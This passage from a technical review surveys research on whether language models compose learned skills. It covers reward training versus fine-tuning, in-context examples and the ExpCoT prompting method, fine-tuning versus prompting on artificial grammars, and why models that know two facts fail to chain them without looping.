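| Binary reward | 18.6 | 23.8 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| Composite reward | 23.9 | 24.4 | 83.4 | 83.6 |

With ten attempts, the fine-tuned model did almost as well as the reward-trained ones. It could already write most of the correct answers that they could, but it often ranked another answer higher. Fu and Liu draw the same conclusion. All three models still failed on about three quarters of the length split. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, and the advantage of reward training was clearest on answers of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training limit of 22.

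Another result casts doubt on whether scoring the whole answer caused the improvement. Fu and Liu trained one version of Llama with the parts score as its only reward, which ignores order and repetition. It reached 21.0% on the length split, compared with 18.5% for the exact-match reward, and both scored about 81.5% on the hardest CFQ split. If the benefit came from judging how the complete output was composed, a reward that ignores composition should not have worked as well. Perhaps any reward that correlates with correctness is enough to raise the probability of answers that were already fairly likely. Extra training could also explain part of the gain, since each reward-trained model started from a fine-tuned one and the comparison includes no model given the same amount of extra training on imitation.

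### Whether reward training can teach new compositions

Researchers have found the same pattern outside these datasets. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models catch up with their reward-trained versions when both get many attempts, which suggests that the training mostly brings out solutions the base model could already find. However, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites reports that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

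Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string operations under meaningless names. For example, "func_16" might remove repeated letters. They then trained it on problems that nest two operations, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on operations that had not appeared in those nested problems. Unlike Fu and Liu's models, this one wrote out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning on two-operation problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-operation problems and from 1% to 15% on four-operation ones.

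Yuan and colleagues also ran a comparison that Fu and Liu's study lacks. They tested rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. After repeated rounds on the same two-operation training problems, the model solved 15% of new two-operation problems, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning. With rejection fine-tuning, it never solved more than 2.6% of three-operation problems. On five-operation problems, the reward-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with 1,024. On easy problems the lead shrank with more attempts, as it did in Fu and Liu's study. Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging over easy and hard problems hides what a model has learned.

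Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer a reason why imitating a model's own successes works less well than reinforcement learning. They trained a small transformer from scratch to simplify strings within a limit on output length. Harder problems required combining steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can rewrite "bae" as "a" in a single step. The starting model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while reinforcement learning made them solvable within 16. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then leveled off. It kept whole successful solutions, so the model also learned to imitate any invalid steps in them. GRPO uses the failures as well. As in the group of eight above, it strengthens whatever is more common among correct answers than among wrong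 answers to the same prompt, so invalid steps that mostly lead to failure become rarer.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts per problem, the reward-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved problems at any of these levels, even with 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, the reward-trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that was neither shown nor required during training.

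Researchers broadly agree that rewarding the parts separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded only single operations, accuracy on those reached about 90%, but it stayed below 25% on two-operation problems and near zero on longer ones. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both.

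He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to update data structures such as lists and search trees, writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning on single insertions and deletions transferred poorly to sequences of them, especially when the two alternated, while training on sequences also improved or preserved performance on single operations. Models fine-tuned on solutions generated from templates did well on problems of the sizes they were trained on but much worse on larger ones, where models trained with reinforcement learning held up better.

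They also prove a bound that helps explain the asymmetry. The chance of failing a task of T steps is at most C × ε, where ε is the error rate on single steps and C measures how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise in the full task. C is never smaller than T. In the worst case, a model that handles 19 of 20 different insertions correctly has a 5% error rate on single steps but fails every chain of all 20, because each chain includes the insertion it gets wrong. When a task involves choosing between branches or merging their results, single-step training may never include the relevant situations, so even a perfect score on single steps doesn't guarantee success on the full task.

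Rewarding combinations does not always work either. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols replace numbers. When the fine-tuning data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part problems, the same reinforcement learning on longer problems brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part by itself.

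Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, got an even less favorable result for reinforcement learning. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, was given three pairs of input and output grids and had to write a program that turned each input into its output, without reasoning first. After fine-tuning on single operations, it produced no correct two-operation program in 512 attempts at each of 500 problems. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it still solved at most 1% of problems within 64 attempts. When fine-tuning included two-operation programs, GRPO raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on the share solved within 512. It gave no detectable gain on programs of three or four operations.

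Ma and Anand attribute the conflict with Yuan and colleagues' results to pretraining, since their own base model could not write such programs. This is plausible, because func_2(func_16(x)) is ordinary code notation and Llama has surely seen many nested function calls, so the rule for combining the operations was familiar even though their names were new. The tasks also differ in that Yuan and colleagues' prompts state which operations to combine and the model only has to carry them out, whereas Ma and Anand's model has to discover the combination. Written reasoning might matter too, although starting GRPO from a model fine-tuned on synthetic reasoning steps did not change Ma and Anand's result.

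GRPO's advantage formula accounts for the most extreme case, because a group with no correct answer provides no signal. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, show that training can fail even when some answers succeed. They analyze a simplified model that already has every individual skill and only has to learn which to use at each step. Training on successful answers makes a choice more likely if

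P(success | the model makes that choice) / P(success | it makes another)

is greater than 1. Suppose the correct first step leads to a right answer 5% of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later on, while a flawed shortcut gets there 10% of the time. The ratio for the correct step is then 0.5 if the shortcut is the only alternative, and training makes the correct step rarer. A weak starting model can therefore learn the wrong composition from accurate rewards.

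Ma and Anand's fine-tuning experiments also show that imitation can teach composition when the examples require it. Many two-operation programs have a shortcut, a single operation that gives the same result. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. All the fine-tuning runs used the same loss function. After training on 100 two-operation programs with shortcuts and 450 single-operation examples, the model solved 1% or less of new two-operation problems, even with 64 attempts at each. With 100 programs that had no shortcut, and grids chosen to rule out simpler explanations, it solved about 18%, and with 250 such programs it solved about 34%.

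## How models use examples given in the prompt

A user can put examples of the parts and of their combination in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how well this works in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), using prompts like the one below. The model does not see the task names.

| Input | Output | Task |
|---|---|---|
| `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand | opposites |
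| `Sad Less #` | Less Sad | swap |
| `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless | opposites and swap |
| `* Rich Humble #` | ? | opposites and swap |

The right answer is "Proud Poor". The models have already learned that "poor" is the opposite of "rich", but they have to infer from the examples that an asterisk means opposites and a number sign means a swap. A task like the last one, which combines two simpler tasks, is called a composite task.

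### Where the tasks come from

Liu and colleagues took their tasks from *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024), which usually gave models examples of the simple tasks only. In one prompt, an asterisk means "capitalize this word" and parentheses mean "swap these words", so `( * bell * ford )` should become FORD BELL. Nine Llama and Mistral models scored at least 98% on each simple task but only 0–42% on the composite. When the examples were composites, the same models scored 66–100%, so they could do the composite task but mostly didn't infer it from examples of its parts.

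Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of composite. In some, each operation has its own input, as when "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT" by adding one to the number and capitalizing the word. In others, one operation applies to the result of another, as in f(g(x)). The table shows the range of scores across the nine models.

| Composite task | Inputs | Simple examples only | Composite examples |
|---|---|---|---|
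| Capitalize word, add one to number | separate | 57–99% | 98–100% |
| Capitalize and swap | shared | 0–42% | 66–100% |
| Past tense and swap | shared | 0–62% | 86–98% |
| Opposites and swap | shared | 0% | 0–37% |

Xu and colleagues describe the harder composites as sequential, but capitalizing and swapping give the same result in either order. These composites may be harder because both operations apply to the same words. The zeros in the last row are partly due to trouble with opposites, which the models got right only 51–68% of the time for single words. But a model that gets 61% of opposites right would get two right about 37% of the time, so zero is still much lower than you would expect from its accuracy on single words.

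Models can fail to combine two tasks even when each task applies to a separate input. The Llama models scored nearly perfectly on putting a verb in the past tense and on adding one to a number, but they scored between 14% and 80% when they had to do both.

Xu and colleagues also analyze a one-layer attention network without nonlinearities. They assume that each simple task depends on its own dimensions of the input, that its examples vary almost only in those dimensions, and that the two tasks' dimensions are nearly uncorrelated. Under these assumptions, accuracy with examples of both tasks is, with high probability, at least the sum of the accuracies with examples of each task alone. A composite answer in this model consists of the simple answers side by side, so the theory fits tasks with separate inputs but not tasks in which one operation's result feeds into another.

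### More simple examples, lower accuracy

Liu and colleagues put examples of simple and composite tasks in the same prompt. They tested 12 models: seven Llama and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two Mistral models, Llama 3.3 70B, and two models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The nine composite tasks combined opposites, swapping, past tense, capitalization and simple addition. Each prompt contained the same number of examples of each simple task, from 2 to 30, and 0 to 10 composite examples. Most tasks had 100 test prompts, each with its examples in four random orders.

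More composite examples improved accuracy on composite questions, as expected, but more simple examples usually lowered it. Llama-13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% as k rose from 2 to 30. The larger models lost little accuracy on easy tasks when they had many composite examples, but they still lost substantially on harder tasks such as opposites and swap. Composite examples also lowered accuracy on simple questions.

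The random order of the examples probably matters. When Liu and colleagues grouped the examples by task for two 7B models, accuracy on opposites and swap changed drastically with the order of the groups. Their main results therefore apply to prompts that jump between tasks, which is not how a person would normally explain a procedure.

### Matching the question to one task

Liu and colleagues propose that the model often matches the question to examples of a single task and performs only that task. For `* Rich Humble #`, it might give only the opposites ("Poor Proud") or only swap the words ("Humble Rich"). To test this, they kept 10 swap examples and 5 composite examples in the prompt and varied the number of opposites examples. As that number grew, the three models whose results they report gave more answers with only the opposites, and fewer with only the swap or with both.

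Models give composite examples much more weight than their numbers alone would. With 30 examples of each simple task and two composite examples, the composites make up only 3% of the examples, yet the 12 models averaged 64% on composite questions. The suggestion that the chance of matching a task is proportional to its number of examples therefore can't be literally true.

Other research supports a looser version of the idea. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt, such as naming a country's capital and naming its continent. They describe the model's output roughly as

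P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over possible tasks. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave noticeable probability to the answers for at least two tasks, although equal numbers of examples did not produce equal probabilities. A small transformer that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch followed the proportions more closely. If a model weighs tasks in this way, more swap examples can make "swap" a more likely reading of the question without making "opposites and swap" any more likely.

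To find out which features of the examples the models match, Liu and colleagues changed the composite examples and the question. In one version, parentheses replaced the asterisk and number sign, so `( Eager Proud )` became "Humble Listless". Adding simple examples then had little effect, which suggests that the shared symbols had caused the interference. In another version, they kept the symbols but changed the operation, so `* Accept Low #` became "ACCEPT LOW". Adding simple examples still affected accuracy, and Liu and colleagues conclude that symbols matter more than content. This version is weaker evidence because the simple examples now contradict the composite ones, which could confuse even a model that composed perfectly.

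They also compared the outputs of three attention layers in Mistral-7B for 100 simple and 100 composite questions. On the task combining opposites and swap, the outputs for simple and composite questions looked about as similar as the outputs for questions of the same kind. On the task combining opposites and past tense, where accuracy is high, the outputs for the two kinds were easier to tell apart. This fits the idea that the model fails when it doesn't recognize a composite question, but the evidence is a correlation in one model across two tasks.

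Showing the intermediate step did not remove the problem. Liu and colleagues rewrote each composite example as a chain of thought, such as `* Rich Humble #`, then `Poor Proud #`, then "Proud Poor". Given `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote `Shrink Disrespect #`, which leaves only the swap. But it then followed the wrong kind of example and applied both operations again, answering "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink".

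### Showing where each example belongs

Liu and colleagues' theory describes why it helps to know which step an example illustrates. Suppose a task has T steps, each drawn from a finite set H of operations. A learner that sees only k_c composite examples, without their intermediate results, can find a rule whose error rate is at most

(T ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k_c

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed for a given error rate therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

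Examples of the simple tasks don't necessarily improve on this. Suppose a learner treats the sets of examples as interchangeable, so that examples of the simple tasks mislead it about the composite task. Suppose also that its expected error on the composite task is no higher than on any simple task. If H contains T operations that give different results on at least a share Δ of inputs, then the learner's expected error on some composite task is at least proportional to Δ.

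Now suppose that the learner knows which step each simple example illustrates, and that the composite examples include intermediate results. Let ε₀ be a share of inputs on which any two operations are sure to disagree. Up to a small constant factor, about

(ln|H| + ln(T/δ)) / ε₀

examples per step are enough to recover the whole procedure with probability at least 1 − δ. With eight operations, ε₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 12 examples for two steps and 15 for ten. In the formula for composite examples alone, the same increase in steps more than triples the requirement.

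These results concern what some learning rule could do, and transformers don't necessarily learn that way. The models also don't treat the examples as fully interchangeable, since they respond to the symbols and attend somewhat more to composite examples.

Liu and colleagues used the theory to develop a method called Expanded Chain-of-Thought (ExpCoT), which writes every example as part of the same procedure and marks the missing parts with question marks.

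| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | `Wet Stand` | `???` |
| Swap | `???` | `Sad Less #` | `Less Sad` |
| Both | `* Rich Humble #` | `Poor Proud #` | `Proud Poor` |

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the nine tasks, with 30 examples of each simple task and two composite examples.

| Model | No intermediate steps | Chain of thought | ExpCoT |
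|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral-8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 63.6% | 66.7% | 73.4% |

ExpCoT raised average accuracy by about 10 points over prompts without intermediate steps and 7 points over ordinary chain of thought. Most models also benefited from additional simple examples when prompted with ExpCoT, though some small models still did worse with them. Llama-3.3-70B did just as well with ordinary chain of thought, so this newer model may not have needed ExpCoT.

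Liu and colleagues found it less effective to label each example only with its task ("simple1", "simple2" or "composite"). These labels raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 11.4 points in the nine models tested, but adding simple examples still lowered accuracy. This supports their view that models need information about where an example fits in the procedure. ExpCoT supplies that information in the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt must already know how to break the task down.

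Choosing better examples can also help. In semantic parsing, the kind of task in COGS and CFQ, researchers usually pick examples similar to the question, but on a compositional split, no example may be similar enough. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) instead used varied examples that together cover the structures needed in the answer, which substantially improved results on three datasets. Coverage also affected accuracy outside language, when *BDH-CQ* (2026) tested a recurrent model on the same 24 grid puzzles with two different sets of examples.

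### Models that learn to use the parts

Transformers can learn to use simple examples if their training rewards it. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained 8-layer transformers from scratch on prompts that always show examples of the parts of a calculation before examples of the whole. The parts are aˣ and bˣ, and the whole is b raised to the power aˣ. Every answer is the remainder after division by 59. For example, if a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the whole is 6⁸, which leaves a remainder of 4. One version of the prompt has ten examples of each part followed by four of the whole. The values of a and b change from prompt to prompt, and the model has to infer them.

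Training included every value of a and b but only 80% of the pairs, and the test used the remaining 20%. The models usually solved the composite task on unseen pairs before seeing any composite example in the prompt. Comparison models, which had seen the component tasks and the composite task only in separate prompts, needed composite examples to begin solving the composite task and still made more errors at the end.

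Lee and colleagues then gave the models simple examples for one pair of numbers and composite questions for another. The models trained with ten or eight examples of each part failed and did not recover with more composite examples, so they had been relying on the parts. During composite questions, probes could read the intermediate values from these models' middle layers much more easily than from the comparison models. The models weren't just copying an earlier answer, because the exponent depends on the remainder after dividing aˣ by 58, while the simple examples show the remainder after dividing by 59. For 2⁶, the remainders are 6 and 5, respectively.

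The model's strategy depended on the training prompts. When these had only four examples of each part and sixteen composite examples, the model used the parts for its first composite answer and then relied more on the composite examples.

This is easier than Liu and colleagues' task in two ways. The examples come in a fixed order, so each example's position shows which step it belongs to. The parts also combine the same way every time, so the network can store that rule in its weights. The result still shows that transformers can use simple examples to compose. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) also reports better compositional generalization in networks trained from scratch to learn from examples in the prompt.

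Some pretrained language models can use definitions this way without special training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on made-up word endings. In one prompt, "small" adds "-il", "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt shows three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for "big one", and asks for the "big many" form of "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

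Eight models gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the copy, six did the reverse, and three were in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B composed. This task may be easier than Liu and colleagues' composite tasks, whose parts share an input, because each ending here depends on a separate part of the request.

Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining. They blocked attention from the answer position either to "many" in the question or to the conflicting "-um" in the closest example. "Many" became the stronger influence between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice passed chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but the model could not write the correct form by itself until about 3.6 trillion. A model may therefore respond to the right part of the question long before it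 can compose the answer.

Training on the task itself worked much faster. Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of the text in SmolLM2-1.7B's continued pretraining with documents that contain definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Within 50 million tokens, the share of probability on the copied answer fell from 82% to almost zero, and by the end of training the model wrote nearly every form correctly. Text that only contained definitions didn't have this effect. In a smaller model, suppressing the attention heads that favored copying didn't produce correct answers either. But training larger models on similar documents brought no reliable gain on other composition tasks, and two of the models got worse at SCAN with examples in the prompt.

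### Comparing fine-tuning and prompting on the same data

It's hard to tell from most studies whether fine-tuning or prompting teaches composition better. In CompoST, for example, the fine-tuned and the best few-shot results usually came from different models. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters the same examples through fine-tuning and in prompts. The examples were strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars.

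Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a new grammatical string than to one made ungrammatical by a single edit. The score is the chance that the model ranks such a pair correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning with up to 32 examples varied much more, with averages for model families ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Given the same examples, fine-tuning usually did better, although in-context learning came close in a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

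The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules for the test. Both methods then performed about equally, and they did well only on the language closest to the original. This test is out-of-distribution, but it isn't a compositional split because the rules themselves are new, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good at recombining known parts.

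In-context learning was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols. Changing the symbols affected it more than changing the grammar did, and it performed worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining. If the model had inferred the grammar as a set of abstract rules, the choice of symbols should have made little difference.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from prompting than from fine-tuning. The researchers mainly tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw conclusions that follow from given statements, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. On a set of invented celebrities, the fine-tuned model could almost never work back from a description to the name, while the same model with the full dataset in its prompt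 was nearly perfect. The gap was smaller on other tests, and prompting helped very little with categories about which the data gave only one fact. A smaller Gemini model did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

Their most direct test of composition uses an invented operation on mathematical expressions, loosely modeled on differentiation. For example, it turns 35ˣ · sin(x) into sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x). The training examples include every type of function but leave out some pairings. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples, and fine-tuning improved with more. Surprisingly, scores on the new pairings were about the same as on new examples of familiar pairings. This could mean that neither method had much trouble recombining the functions. But the score measures overlap with the correct answer, so a nearly correct expression gets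 substantial credit. Counting only exact matches might have shown a larger difference.

Lampinen and colleagues also combined prompting with fine-tuning. They put the training statements in a model's prompt, had it rephrase them and draw inferences from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on this larger dataset did better on the tests of factual inference, often better than with prompting alone. On the invented operation, when there were eight training examples, adding a description of the function types before each answer helped, but adding it after the answer did not. The benefit therefore probably came from writing out the description before answering.

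## Why a model that knows two facts may fail to chain them

A model can look back at the examples in its prompt while it answers, but most of what it knows is stored in its weights, where two facts may be hard to combine. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a model has to combine the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" with the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono. This is called a two-hop question, and John Lennon, the intermediate answer that links the two facts, is called the bridge entity.

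A model that first writes "John Lennon" can retrieve the two facts one at a time. To answer directly, it has to retrieve both in a single pass through its layers. The lower layers have to identify the performer as John Lennon before higher layers can look up his spouse. Information only moves upward, so if the model identifies John Lennon in layer 20 but can only look up his spouse in layer 10, it can't do the second lookup in that pass.

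Training a model on "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" many times doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Lennon's name is already in the input, so the lower layers can look up his spouse, and nothing requires the upper layers to learn the fact too.

### Four kinds of two-hop question

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the problem in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. Each entity and each relation is a single token. A fact looks like "Imagine, performer, John Lennon", and a two-hop question looks like "Imagine, performer, spouse", which the model should complete with "Yoko Ono". (The real tokens are arbitrary symbols, but names make the examples easier to follow.)

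The dataset has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, 20 about each entity. The model trained on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop combinations, which Zhang and colleagues built from a random 95% of the facts. Each of these combined facts appears in about 14 combinations on average. The other 5% are isolated facts, which the model trained on only individually. The test has four kinds of questions, all of them new.

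| First fact | Second fact | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% |
| Combined | Isolated | near zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | near zero |

The model memorized its training combinations fairly quickly. Much later, it began to answer new questions about two combined facts, and later still, questions that start with an isolated fact. Even after 3.5 million training steps, it could not answer questions that end with an isolated fact, although it knew those facts individually.

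Zhang and colleagues isolated individual facts rather than whole entities, so about 19 of the 20 facts about John Lennon would typically still appear in combinations. The model could have learned to find him as a bridge entity and look up his birthplace as the second step, yet still be unable to look up his spouse. It seems to have learned the second step separately for each fact, whereas a general rule for chaining facts would apply to any fact it could recall.

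### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens to find where each step happens. By layer 5, the vector at "performer" strongly predicts "John Lennon". Above layer 5, the vector at "spouse" begins to predict "Yoko Ono". They therefore took the output of layer 5 at "performer" as the model's representation of the bridge entity.

They then used patching to test whether the first step works. In a training combination, they replaced the vector for John Lennon with one from a different fact that has the same answer, such as "Jealous Guy, performer". If the model still outputs "Yoko Ono", its upper layers can use the vector for John Lennon whichever fact produced it. Early in training, the swap rarely worked. It then began to work more often with vectors from combined facts, at about the same time as accuracy rose on new questions about two combined facts. Swaps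 with vectors from isolated facts improved later, along with accuracy on questions that start with an isolated fact. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the upper layers were using the vector.

The matching times are only a correlation, but they suggest that an isolated fact works because the model learns to represent its answer in nearly the same way as it represents that entity elsewhere. The upper layers can already use that representation.

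This leaves the second step. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' account of what the layers must do for a single fact and for a two-hop question.

| Layers | "John Lennon, spouse" | "Imagine, performer, spouse" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Look up Yoko Ono | Look up John Lennon |
| 6–8 | Convert the result into an output | Bring John Lennon to the last position and look up Yoko Ono |

When a model recalls a single fact, its upper layers only convert the entity it has already found into an output. Training teaches these layers to look up a fact from an internal vector only when that fact is the second of two facts combined in a training example. Facts that appear only in isolation are never in that position, so the upper layers never learn to look them up.

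To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final vector at "spouse" from the vectors in earlier layers at the same position, using only a linear map. For single facts, the prediction was almost perfect from layer 5 onward. For two-hop questions, it was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually in the layers above, which suggests that the model was still computing the answer in those layers.

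A good linear fit doesn't prove that the upper layers only convert, so a second experiment blocked attention from "spouse" to the previous position, three layers at a time. Blocking it in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy on single facts but made almost no difference on two-hop questions. Blocking it in layers 6–8 had only a minor effect on single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. The upper layers therefore need to attend to the previous position to answer two-hop questions, but training on single facts hardly teaches them to do so.

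### Retraining the upper layers

If this explanation is right, training the upper layers on isolated facts should fix the failure, even without any new combinations. Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 vectors for entities and relations while the model processed its training combinations. They paired these vectors to form the isolated facts, fed each pair into layer 6 and trained layers 6–8 to output the answer. Between rounds, they returned to ordinary training so that the model would keep its other abilities.

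After 7,750 steps, accuracy had risen substantially on both kinds of question that end with an isolated fact. This is better evidence for the explanation than the linear maps or the blocked attention, because the experiment supplied only what should be missing if the explanation is right. The method would be awkward to use on a real language model, though, because someone would have to find the right layers and build suitable vectors for every fact.

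### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues built one by making the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so whatever the bottom half learns about John Lennon's spouse is also available in the top half.

Sharing weights helps only if the model represents John Lennon in a similar way whether it has read his name or worked it out. Training seems to produce this similarity in the looped model. Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with the layer-1 vector for the same entity when its name was in the input. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the standard one.

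The looped models could answer all four kinds of question. The column headings give the first fact and then the second.

| Model and facts | Combined, combined | Isolated, combined | Combined, isolated | Isolated, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
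| Llama style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The 84% may come from a deeper network. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues report about 60% accuracy for a looped model on questions with two isolated facts, and find that accuracy rises with the number of layers. The Wikidata facts are real, but they come from an unusually dense set built around 100 well-connected people. That density let Zhang and colleagues train on 7.2 combinations per combined fact. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a widely used collection of multi-hop questions, has only about 0.5 per fact.

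Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights, by training the top four layers on the input vectors for every fact. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but it reached 4% when both facts were, and fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was. The upper layers can evidently learn the lookups they lack, but adding those lookups separately can damage the model's accuracy on combinations it already handled well.

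Kohli and colleagues got similar results with a dataset of the same size and design. Their standard eight-layer model found the bridge entity in questions about two isolated facts but never answered them correctly. A looped model that applied four layers twice learned to answer them, but only long after it had memorized its training data and mastered new questions about combined facts. Applying the layers four times instead of twice cut training from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000. With extra loops at test time, their models could follow chains longer than any in training, but too many loops made the answers worse.

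Looping doesn't always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped transformer remained far from perfect, especially on facts that had never appeared in combinations during training. The paper used two sets of 5,000 facts with no entities in common, and took all the training combinations from one set.

### Training on every token

Kohli and colleagues trained their models to predict only the answers, whereas language models learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares the two methods on the same kind of paired fact sets. The facts are simple sentences, such as "a's mother is b" for a single fact and "a's mother's birthplace is c" for a combination.

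A standard eight-layer transformer, a plain looped transformer and the *DiscoLoop* model correctly answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the isolated set, with either training method. This is fairly weak evidence against looping, because the models had hardly learned to chain facts at all and also answered fewer than 32% of new questions about the combined set. Zhang and Chen gave them two combinations per fact in that set, and four in another experiment, compared with about seven in the two studies where looping worked. A looped model probably needs many combinations before it learns a reusable second step.

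Zhang and Chen then designed looped models called Baton, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the same vector the model would receive if the name were in the input. When trained to predict only answers, the best version averaged 99% accuracy on questions about the isolated set. When they changed only this step and passed the bridge as an ordinary internal vector, accuracy fell to 2%, even though the first loop still found the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time. The altered model still scored 92% on the combined set. This closely fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation, since the model had found the right entity and had learned the fact, but couldn't use the entity to look it up.

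Training on every token made the ability less stable. The same version of Baton reached an average peak of 78% on the isolated set, then fell to 49%. It still recalled every individual fact in that set and usually found the right bridge, so the second step must have deteriorated. In a related experiment, Zhang and Chen stopped training the model on the tokens before the answer in two-hop sentences, and accuracy stayed at 99–100%.

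One of these tokens creates a conflict, because the next word after "a's mother's" might be "birthplace", and next-token training then pushes the vector at that point to predict "birthplace" instead of the mother's name. Another version of Baton takes its bridge from this position, and it scored zero on the isolated set when trained on every token. When Zhang and Chen removed that one target, its score peaked at 93% but later fell to 6%, and they don't know why it fell. Their sentences all follow one template, so it is also unclear how much of this happens in models trained on ordinary text.

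### Fine-tuned and pretrained language models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans had already found a similar failure in fine-tuned language models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They taught Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o facts about invented people, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included two-hop questions about 450 such chains but only the single facts for another 243. All four models learned the single facts. They could often answer questions about the 243 chains when they wrote out their reasoning, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

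If the order of the layers were the only problem, facts spread evenly across the layers should have been in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama by training the lowest layers on the first facts and the layers above them on the second facts, but direct answers remained close to chance.

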